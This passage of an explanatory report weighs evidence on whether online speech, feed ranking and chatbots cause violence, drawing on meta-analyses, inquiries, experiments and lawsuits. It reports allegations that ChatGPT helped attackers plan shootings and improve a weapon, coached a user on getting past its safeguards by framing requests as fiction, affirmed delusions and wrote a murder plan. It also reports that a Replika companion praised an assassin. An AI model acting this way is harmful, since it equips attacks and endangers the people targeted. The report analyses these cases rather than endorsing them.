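| Coordination | Groups, including people who would not act alone | At the time and place they agreed |
| Information about a target | Anyone already willing | Soon after a name or address appears |

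Information about a target may redirect violence without increasing it, since a person who looks up an address might otherwise have attacked someone else.

The studies of places give some hints about how online speech might lead to violence. In the United States, the increase in hate crime linked to Twitter came from people acting alone, so coordination does not easily explain it. Germany's deletion law seems to have reduced attacks without making people friendlier to refugees, which is hard to explain if the posts worked by persuasion.

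*Online Radicalization and Far-Right Mobilization*, a set of research notes, summarises work by Bailard and colleagues (2024) on 31 months of Telegram messages from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. Messages about grievances or pride in the group tended to precede violent events, but explicit calls to action did not. This fits the approval route better than coordination, although members may have planned in private chats. Messages about pride also became more common after nonviolent protests, so a run of protests could have produced both the messages and the violence.

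### What the reviews of individuals found

The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes research summaries for policymakers, has issued two reviews that pool studies of individuals. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) covers 53 studies, 49 observational and four experimental. It separates radical attitudes, such as support for political violence, from radical behaviour, meaning participation in it. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) covers 55 studies, 25 correlational and 30 experimental or quasi-experimental. It examines 43 outcomes, from depression to hate crime.

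In the table, *r* is a correlation, and *r*² is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Both *g* and *d* are the difference between exposed and unexposed people, in standard deviations.

| Review | Outcome | Evidence | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfowicz and colleagues | Radical attitudes after a single exposure | 12 experimental samples | *g* = 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) |
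| Wolfowicz and colleagues | Radical attitudes and coming across radical content online | 9 observational estimates | *r* = 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) |
| Wolfowicz and colleagues | Radical behaviour and coming across such content | 4 observational estimates | *r* = 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Wolfowicz and colleagues | Radical behaviour and seeking it out | 5 observational estimates | *r* = 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |
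| Madriaza and colleagues | Negative attitudes to the targeted group | 8 experiments | *d* = 0.41 (0.01 to 0.82) |
| Madriaza and colleagues | Support for political violence | 2 experiments | *d* = 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) |
| Madriaza and colleagues | Violent behaviour | 2 correlational studies | *d* = 0.47 (0.33 to 0.61) |
| Madriaza and colleagues | Hate crime in an area | 2 studies of places | *d* = −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.06) |

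The two reviews have similar estimates for violent behaviour, since a *d* of 0.47 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, but they share much of their data. Only seven of the 53 publications in the earlier review measured behaviour, and three of those used the same survey of 6,020 young people in Belgium. About four-fifths of the participants in the later review's estimate also came from that survey. The rest were American children with an average age of 13.

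The figure of 0.23 for coming across radical content is based on four estimates, but two of them measured general social media use. The two that did concern radical content gave a correlation of 0.17.

Most of the behaviour was also self-reported and much less serious than terrorism. When Wolfowicz and colleagues separated the studies, exposure had a correlation of 0.32 with self-reported violence and 0.13 with terrorism in studies that compared terrorists with other people. Chance could explain the gap, or people who admit to violence in a questionnaire may also be more willing to admit watching extremist videos.

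The experiments avoid this problem, but only one of the four in the earlier review showed people openly extremist material, an Islamic State propaganda video lasting about six minutes. The others used political messages, news stories, and clips of protests and action films. The pooled effect of the four experiments is tiny. If we picked one exposed and one unexposed participant at random, the exposed one would have the more radical attitudes about 52 times in 100. We also cannot learn from single exposures in a laboratory what years of daily exposure do.

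Madriaza and colleagues found a larger effect on attitudes towards the targeted group (0.41), but removing one of the eight experiments cuts it to 0.19, which is not statistically significant. A standard correction for unpublished studies adds four imaginary experiments to balance the results, which turns the estimate slightly negative, but this correction is unreliable with so few studies.

The finding on support for political violence comes from only 373 people. One of the two experiments behind it showed Muslims in Austria political propaganda hostile to Muslims, so it tested whether such propaganda makes its targets, rather than its intended audience, more willing to use violence.

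The last row of the table doesn't refute the studies of places either. Dividing any effect by the variation among hundreds of thousands of observations, nearly all with no attack, makes it look tiny. One of the review's conversion formulas would turn the 35 percent difference in the German Facebook study into a *d* of about 0.01, well inside the interval around zero.

Madriaza and colleagues nonetheless write in their conclusion that "exposure to hate increases the likelihood of online and offline violence". They are more careful in their results section, where they rule out a causal reading of the two studies of violent behaviour. The reviews do show that people who see more hateful or extremist material are more likely to report violence, but also that few studies have measured violence. *Radicalization and the internet*, a review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, still finds gaps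 in research that follows people over time or tests cause and effect.

### People who go looking for it

The main alternative explanation is self-selection, in which people inclined to violence may seek out violent material. A separate trait can also lead to both exposure and violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people with low self-control are more likely to come across radical content, and low self-control is also one of the stronger predictors of political violence.

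Suppose a city has 10,000 young men, and 1,000 of them are thrill-seekers. The extremist videos they watch have no effect on anyone:

| | Men | Watch the videos | Commit violence | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill-seekers | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 60 |
| Others | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 190 | 69 |

Of the 1,500 who watch, 69 (4.6 percent) are violent, compared with 121 (1.4 percent) of the 8,500 who do not. Viewers are more than three times as likely to be violent, although the videos caused none of the violence. A researcher who compared thrill-seekers only with other thrill-seekers would find no difference between viewers and non-viewers, but most surveys do not measure every trait of this kind. Both reviews also preferred raw correlations, which are not adjusted for any such traits.

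Asking people whether they sought the material or stumbled on it helps only a little. Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,509 people about both in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*, and sorted them into six groups. The largest group had almost no contact with radicalising material. Two groups came across it but rarely sought it, and the other three came across it and sought it to different degrees. No group sought the material without also stumbling on it, so a survey limited to accidental exposure will include many people who also seek it out.

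A better approach is to question the same people more than once. The earlier Campbell review includes a study in Israel that accounted for people's existing beliefs and found no link between exposure and later radical attitudes. That is only one study, and it measured attitudes rather than violence.

Hateful posts may still affect people who seek them out. A man may look for hateful posts because he is angry and become angrier by reading them, a process that media researchers call a reinforcing spiral. In that case the posts have some effect, but the raw correlation overstates it.

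### Why most extremists never attack anyone

*Faces of radicalism* (Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of radicals, meaning people who support or justify terrorism, ever commit a terrorist offence. This suggests that immersion in hateful material is not enough to make most people violent. To see how attackers differ from other radicals, the study compared the Facebook activity of 48 Palestinian attackers in the 100 days before their attacks with that of non-violent radicals, two for each attacker.

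The users' online contacts, their focus on the cause, the material they shared and the reactions they received all helped to distinguish the groups. But the evidence on approval from other users is mixed. The 2022 review cites a comparison in which terrorists and non-violent radicals received about the same number of likes.

Wolfowicz's *Bark Vs. Bite* reports that the most vocal radicals appeared the least likely to turn violent, though some do. He suggests that posting from home may replace violence for some people. It is also possible that people planning an attack keep quiet because they know the security services are watching.

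*More alike than unlike* (Stefanska and Carter, 2026) used prison files on 163 men in England and Wales who had committed terrorist or extremist offences, and classed 79 as violent and 84 as non-violent. The violent men more often had a history of violence, trouble in their relationships, and attitudes that favoured violence. Major mental disorders were more common among the non-violent men. Previous violence matters because it may have begun before any contact with extremist material. But the division between the groups is imprecise, because the non-violent group included men who had incited others or trained as terrorists without acting on it, and some of them might have attacked later if the police had not arrested them.

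Comparisons like these help explain why some extremists become attackers, but they cannot measure the full effect of online speech. If the same posts drew both groups into extremism, they would have read similar material, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the posts had not contributed to the attacks.

### What the Christchurch inquiry could establish

On 15 March 2019 an Australian man shot and killed 51 people and wounded 40 others at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to the New Zealand Government, he pleaded guilty a year later and received the country's first sentence of life without parole. His guilty plea meant no trial tested the evidence about his motives. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Attack on Christchurch Mosques investigated instead and published a report of nearly 800 pages, *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020).

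Newshub's *Christchurch terror attack gunman donated to far-right YouTuber Stefan Molyneux* (2020) quotes the report's finding that the man's "thinking was affected by what was said in far-right online communities". His donation to Molyneux is good evidence that he valued such material, because it cost him money and he made it before anyone asked about his motives. The inquiry also found that he used YouTube to learn how to modify his weapons, according to International Business Times' *How YouTube Content Played A Role In Mass Shooting*. That links the platform directly to the attack, but a video about modifying a rifle need not be hateful.

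The finding that drew the most attention has a weaker basis. Cohen's *New Zealand shooting inquiry finds shooter was radicalized on YouTube* cites a passage in which the attacker said that he rarely commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration". This may be true, but he may also have wanted to draw attention away from forums he cared about.

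Even sincere attackers can be wrong about what influenced them. In interviews that Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders said the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a strong effect on other people's. Most of the Rwandan killers who spoke to researchers also denied that radio had led them to take part in the genocide.

Even a well-funded inquiry can miss online activity. For their book *He Told Us*, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski collected social media messages and traced the attacker's life online. Massey University's commentary *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026) describes a large gap between what they found and what the inquiry disclosed, although the inquiry could compel people to testify.

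Even a complete record of the Christchurch attacker's online activity would not show what he would have done without the material he saw. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Attack on Christchurch Mosques' *Consolidated findings* (2020) describe an attack by one individual after years of planning. Coordination is therefore an unlikely explanation, and it is hard to believe that a single inflammatory post set him off. It remains plausible that the material persuaded him, that the approval of like-minded strangers encouraged him, or that he was already looking for a cause to kill for. An inquiry into one attack cannot establish which explanation is right, because it does not study people who watched the same channels and attacked nobody.

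### Why exposure barely predicts who will attack

Exposure to hateful posts is common. In surveys that Madriaza and colleagues cite, 53 percent of Americans, 48 percent of Finns and 39 percent of Britons aged 15 to 30 said they had seen hateful material online. Suppose that half the adults in a country of 10 million adults see such posts, and that seeing them really does double a person's risk of attacking someone:

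| | Adults | Attackers a year | Attackers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the posts | 5 million | 20 | 4 |
| Did not see them | 5 million | 10 | 2 |

Without the posts, the first group would also have had 10 attackers, so the posts account for 10 of the 30 attackers, or a third. Of the 5 million people who saw the posts, 4,999,980 attacked nobody. Someone shown an attacker and a randomly chosen other adult, and told only whether each had seen the posts, would identify the attacker about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin. The correlation between exposure and attacking would be only about 0.0006, even though the posts are a major cause of violence in this country.

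Removing the posts would prevent ten attacks a year, but nobody could identify the ten people it had stopped. A platform therefore cannot dismiss the danger by pointing out that almost all of its users are peaceful. A prosecutor also cannot infer that a defendant is dangerous, or that the posts caused his crime, just because he read them.

More detailed data help less than we might expect when attackers are rare. Suppose software that analyses Facebook profiles catches 80 percent of future attackers and wrongly flags 20 percent of non-violent radicals. In a sample like that of Wolfowicz and colleagues, with 48 attackers and 96 non-violent radicals, it would flag about 38 attackers and 19 others, so two-thirds of its warnings would be right. Among 10,000 radicals, of whom 50 will attack someone, it would flag 40 attackers and 1,990 others, so only 2 percent would be right. Wolfowicz and colleagues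 report that security services' attempts to identify terrorists from the language of their posts have already led to many false arrests, which may create new grievances and make further violence more likely.

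## What is known about violence linked to AI?

People who say that AI causes violence may mean any of three things, and each needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems spread inciting posts further than a plain feed would, and more attacks follow | The same users and posts with a chronological feed |
| Generated text, images or video incite more than human-made material | The same audience with what people could have written, filmed or faked by older means |
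| A chatbot's conversation leads a user to violence | The same user with a search engine, a forum or nobody to talk to |

Researchers have measured how feeds and generated text change opinions, but not how they change the number of attacks. The evidence on chatbots consists mostly of individual cases.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State, the army killed civilians, raped women and burned villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh. People who say a ranking system contributed to mass killing cite this case most often.

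The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and checked their accounts against satellite images, documents and video. This is strong evidence of who killed whom. For Facebook's role, the mission relied on a collection of hateful posts and on the fact that, for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. It called the platform a useful instrument for people spreading hate, but did not estimate how much violence resulted. It said this question must be "independently and thoroughly examined", and regretted that Facebook would not supply figures for the country. The mission's chairman had gone further in March 2018, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

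*The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) claims that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. Amnesty interviewed refugees and drew on internal company documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to one document, more than 70 percent of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests a video to someone who has just watched another.

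The 70 percent figure is good evidence that a recommendation system spread hateful material. It doesn't measure how much the system enlarged the video's audience, because some of those viewers would have found the video through friends or Wirathu's followers. It also doesn't show whether the extra viewers already agreed with him, or whether any of them attacked anyone. Most of the other leaked documents that Amnesty used concern Facebook worldwide.

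The timing of the posts does not show whether they caused the killings either. Researcher Raymond Serrato examined about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group that supported Buddhist hardliners. Activity jumped when the militants attacked the police outposts, and interactions roughly tripled. The same attacks prompted the army's operation, so online activity and killings would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

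Large-scale violence against the Rohingya began before most people in Myanmar were online. Riots in Rakhine in 2012 displaced about 140,000 people, when about 1% of the population used the internet. In 2017, soldiers acting on orders did most of the killing. Facebook could have influenced the soldiers, the officers who gave the orders, or the local civilians who joined in, but each claim would need different evidence.

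In Myanmar, as in Rwanda, some of the propaganda came from the same institution that did the killing. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the army secretly ran its own Facebook pages. Those pages had large followings and would have reached many people even in a chronological feed. Facebook may well have made the violence worse, but its ranking system could have added little or a great deal to that effect, and neither investigation could establish which.

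### Experiments that change the feed

Several teams have randomly assigned people to altered feeds, which solves the problem of self-selection. The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics design studies of Facebook and Instagram.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, giving some of them a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The usual ranking system was therefore showing users more insults and less unreliable news than a chronological feed would. A chronological feed might spread a rumour about a migrant further, but not abuse of migrants. The change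 had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

For three months, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from politically like-minded sources. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they report no measurable change in eight attitudes and rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is a much firmer null result than most in this field.

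But Meta had emergency measures in place around the election to limit misinformation and incitement. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the comparison was therefore with an unusually restrained ranking system, so ordinary ranking might have looked worse.

Twitter's ranking algorithm increased hostility in the feed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 users in early 2023, comparing the tweets the algorithm chose with those a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46 percent expressed hostility to the other side and 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 38 and 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. The audit measured amplification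 directly and found a moderate effect, since most of the hostility was also present in the chronological feed.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers reorder their feeds without needing the platform's permission. A language model scored each political post for hostility to the other party and contempt for democratic rules, including support for partisan violence, and the extension moved posts expressing these attitudes up or down the feed. After ten days, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

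Two points is a small change, though it came from ten days of reordering one feed. The experiment changed the amount of hostile material directly instead of replacing the whole algorithm, which may be why it found an effect and the 2020 studies didn't. Support for violence was one of the criteria used to classify posts, but the experiment didn't measure violence by the participants. A sample of 1,256 people was too small for that.

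*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier and colleagues (2026), suggests another reason for the earlier null results. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back, because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. If that is generally true, experiments that switch ranking off will understate what years of ranking have already done. Neither change significantly affected hostility towards the other party.

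The only very large experiment outside the United States took place in India, on a video platform similar to TikTok. Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reports that the trial replaced personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for some of its 8 million participants. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent, mainly because users who liked such posts spent less time on the platform. These users also engaged more with the toxic posts they did see, and survey evidence suggests that some moved to other services. A potential attacker is more likely to be one of these users than an average user, so the 27 percent figure probably overstates how much less toxic content such a person would see.

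None of these experiments measured violence. Like the trials that paid people to leave Facebook, they changed only individual feeds, so they could not detect effects that operate through groups.

### Southport and the riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, posts on X gave the attacker a Muslim-sounding name, Ali Al-Shakati, and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The name was invented, and the attacker was born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Over the next week rioters fought police in many towns and tried to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth.

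The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X from over 18,000 accounts by the afternoon of 30 July. It also found that X had listed the name among its trending topics and that TikTok had suggested it as a search. The platforms' systems thus showed the rumour to people who had not looked for it. But the count includes posts that denied the rumour, and nobody has estimated how far it would have spread without the recommendations.

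The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* in July 2025, after questioning platform executives and taking evidence from researchers and regulators. It concluded that the companies' business models reward engaging content even when it is false or harmful, and that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the spread of misinformation during the summer 2024 riots. Because the companies disclose so little, the committee had little data on how their ranking systems had behaved, and it based its conclusion on testimony and the companies' commercial incentives. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had already written in October 2024 of a "clear connection" between online activity and the disorder. Such a connection can include people using the platforms to announce where the next riot would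 be.

The false name cannot explain all of the week's disorder. The police said on the day of the attack that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and on 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish his real name. Rioters attacked the hotels in Rotherham and Tamworth on 4 August. Some may not have heard or believed the correction, and others evidently had grievances that did not depend on who the killer was. The police inspectorate found in 2025 that most offenders lived locally and that no single group had planned the disorder. The Children's Commissioner for England, whose office interviewed 14 of the children charged, heard more about curiosity, excitement and dislike of the police than about online rumours. However, like the Rwandan prisoners, children who followed their friends into the street may not know what had brought those friends there.

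Generative AI played a part. An X account called Europe Invasion posted a generated image of bearded men with knives outside Parliament, chasing a crying child in a Union Jack shirt. It received about 900,000 views. Supporters also made anti-immigrant songs with AI tools and shared them on TikTok. But the most consequential falsehood of the week was an invented name for the killer and a claim that he had arrived by boat, neither of which required AI. An image like the Parliament one was also plainly an illustration. It expressed a view that its audience probably already held and made no claim about the killer that a reader could have mistaken for fact.

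Later unrest fits the same pattern. In July 2025, groups in the Spanish town of Torre-Pacheco went looking for North Africans to attack after a beating injured a 68-year-old man. People shared genuine footage of a different assault as if it showed that beating. During protests in Los Angeles a month earlier, someone posted AI-generated videos of a fictitious National Guard soldier, and Grok, the chatbot on X, misidentified genuine photographs of soldiers sleeping on floors as coming from Afghanistan. The videos and Grok's error could mislead people about the protests, but neither was a call to violence.

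### Is generated propaganda more effective?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write articles making the same claims. They tested both kinds of article on a sample of 8,221 Americans. Agreement with the claims was 24 percent among people who read nothing, 47 percent among those who read the original articles and 44 percent among those who read GPT-3's.

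On that evidence, AI-generated text is no more persuasive than human propaganda. It costs far less to produce, so its main effect could come from volume. But publishing more articles does not persuade more people if the same readers still see the same number of articles.

GPT-3 is now very old, and conversation may persuade people more than better-written articles would. Hackenburg and colleagues had newer models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). A conversation changed opinions considerably more than a fixed message written by the same model, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The issues were ordinary policy questions on which many people have no firm view, and changing someone's opinion on such a question is very different from persuading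 them to commit violence.

A chatbot could also reduce violence by talking some users out of false stories about a hated group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief in those theories fell by about a fifth on average, and most of the drop remained two months later. That experiment did not measure violence either.

### The chatbot cases now in court

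On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Florida's authorities, ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims, which gun and ammunition to use, and how an attack involving children would attract more press coverage.

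OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. In its motion to dismiss the case, which Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises, the company also argues that the attack was not something it could have foreseen, and that the law did not oblige it to alert anybody.

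OpenAI's reply about public information is an argument about the marginal effect of AI. By that argument, ChatGPT's answer changed nothing if Ikner could have learned the student union's busiest hour from a search engine or by walking past it. But a particular person may not find, understand or trust information that is publicly available. A chatbot can also combine scattered facts into something close to a plan. The logs could show what ChatGPT told Ikner, but not how far he would have got with Google.

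The other large group of cases concerns Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to alert the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

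Relying on unnamed sources, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported in November that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the Tumbler Ridge shooter had made, helped her improve it, and advised her on getting round the chatbot's safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) repeats these claims.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not telling the police about the banned account, but the company still contests liability. On 7 December it told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also denied that updates in late 2025 had made violent content easier for her to obtain. The safeguards often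 worked, by those figures, but the figures don't include how many dangerous prompts ChatGPT answered, and even one useful answer about a weapon could outweigh many refusals.

The only significant ruling so far is procedural. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled that OpenAI had not justified keeping the chat logs secret, and allowed only narrow redactions. As of early December 2026, no court in any of these cases has decided whether the conversations contributed to the killings.

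The claims in these suits also rest on different counterfactuals. Whether ChatGPT encouraged or equipped the shooter depends on what she would have done with no chatbot, or with one that always refused. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends instead on what would have happened if she had still used ChatGPT, leaving logs to report, and OpenAI had made the call. A jury could accept that a call would have saved eight lives and still believe that ChatGPT did nothing to make her violent.

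Other suits allege that ChatGPT strengthened a user's delusions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and himself in August 2025, says ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A November 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Illness could also explain these cases, since psychotic people formed murderous delusions about their families before chatbots existed. But a relative or a doctor might have contradicted those delusions, and an agreeable chatbot may not.

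An older British case shows how the order of events can help establish cause. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the Replika app, which replied admiringly when he told it he was an assassin. But he had opened the account only that month, after applying for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. So the chatbot did not give him the idea, though its approval may have strengthened his resolve.

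### What the states allege

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company hid serious risks and sold a product that "facilitates and encourages harm", including violence (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state is also conducting a criminal investigation, which it opened after prosecutors read Ikner's chat logs. In September, it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

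On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints therefore do not represent eight independent investigations. Florida's 83-page complaint is similarly limited because it relies largely on news articles and other public reports (Сизов, 2026, *Флорида звинувачує OpenAI та Сем Альтмана у створенні небезпеки для дітей*).

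The states mainly accuse OpenAI of describing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Violence is one of their examples, along with suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and the misuse of children's data. A court could agree that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused any attack, so a victory for the states would be weak evidence that it had.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog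 group, found that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

### Cases without a rate

Lawsuits over violence linked to AI cover only attackers who used a chatbot. They leave out users who described the same fantasies and hurt nobody, and attackers who never used a chatbot. Chatbots have so many users that some attackers would have used one by coincidence.

Suppose a country has 200 million adults, half of whom use a chatbot, and 8,000 of whom kill somebody each year. If chatbots have no effect, about 4,000 of the killers will be users. If one in fifty of those 4,000 had discussed violence with the chatbot, 80 killers a year would leave disturbing logs, each of which could support a lawsuit. Now suppose that chatbots raise their users' risk of killing by 5 percent. That would add 200 killings a year, a serious harm, but researchers could not identify those killings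 from the logs alone, and might not even detect that chatbots had caused any.

The closest thing to a published rate of violence linked to AI is a figure about mental illness. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company did not say how many were violent, and some people in any population that size would have psychosis even if they had never used a chatbot.

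The only figure available on violence linked to AI is a count of police referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. That is well under one referral per million users, but the number depends on how many conversations OpenAI reviews and how alarming a conversation must be before the company contacts the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. If OpenAI hired more reviewers, referrals would rise even if users became less violent.

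A referral may also prevent violence. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). His lawyer said he had owned no guns, so it is uncertain whether he would have attacked her. If he would have, confiding in a chatbot may have saved her life, because he might otherwise have told nobody.

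OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful here, the report would need to show how many users discuss harming others, how many of them have their conversations read by reviewers, and what later happened to the people OpenAI reported and to similar people it did not report.

### Which earlier results carry over

Several of the older findings came from media with no ranking system. RTLM was a radio station, and WhatsApp delivers messages in the order people send them. VK did not introduce an algorithmic feed until 2016, after the period of the Russian study. Twitter introduced one that same year, partway through the rise in American hate crime. If those studies are right, speech can increase violence without algorithmic ranking, so showing that Facebook increased violence would not prove that its algorithm did.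 The German estimates come from a platform that did rank posts, but they measure the effect of the whole platform. We cannot subtract one country's estimate from another's to find what ranking adds, because the places, outcomes and people differ too much.

The finding that effects appear mainly where hostility already exists probably applies to AI too. A ranking system that learns from what people click will show a hostile user more hostile posts, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will tend to agree with hostile ones. If so, AI would most affect the few people already close to violence, and experiments on average users would barely detect the effect.

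Germany's deletion law seems to have reduced attacks without changing attitudes, so effects on attitudes are not a reliable measure of effects on violence. Neither the null results of the 2020 feed experiments nor the 2-point change in attitudes that Piccardi found establishes whether feed ranking affects violence.

A direct test would have to change the feed for whole towns. In the invented country of the first section, ranking raised attacks from 25 to 30 a year per 100 exposed towns. If a network randomly assigned 100 such towns to a feed with ranking and 100 to a feed without it, a one-year trial would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting that difference, assuming that attacks occur independently. With 1,000 towns in each group, the chance would still be under 60 percent. Only the platforms could run this trial, and so far they have let outsiders measure clicks and opinions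 rather than attacks.

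## What proof of causation do courts and health scientists require?

Judges and health officials often have to decide before anyone has run the ideal study. They use different standards of proof because the consequences of a wrong decision differ. For example, imprisoning a man for deaths he did not cause is a worse mistake than printing an unnecessary warning on a packet.

| Decision | Must violence have followed? | What somebody has to show |
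|---|---|---|
| Punish incitement to genocide | No | A direct public call, made with genocidal intent |
| Punish instigation of genocide | Yes | The speech contributed substantially to the killing |
| Punish advocacy of lawbreaking (US) | No | Intent, and likely, imminent lawbreaking |
| Restrict a category of speech (US) | Not necessarily | A real problem that the restriction is needed to solve |
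| Award damages | Yes | A sufficient link between the defendant's conduct and the injury |
| Warn the public | Yes, across a population | The weight of all the evidence |

### The trial of RTLM's founders

In December 2003 the United Nations' International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of RTLM, the historian Ferdinand Nahimana and the lawyer Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, along with Hassan Ngeze, editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. The presiding judge, Navanethem Pillay, said that Nahimana had caused thousands of deaths "without a firearm", according to *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007). The tribunal's *Summary of Judgement, Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007) lists convictions for both genocide and direct and public incitement to commit genocide. In *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor* (2007), the appeal judges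 explained why the two crimes require different proof.

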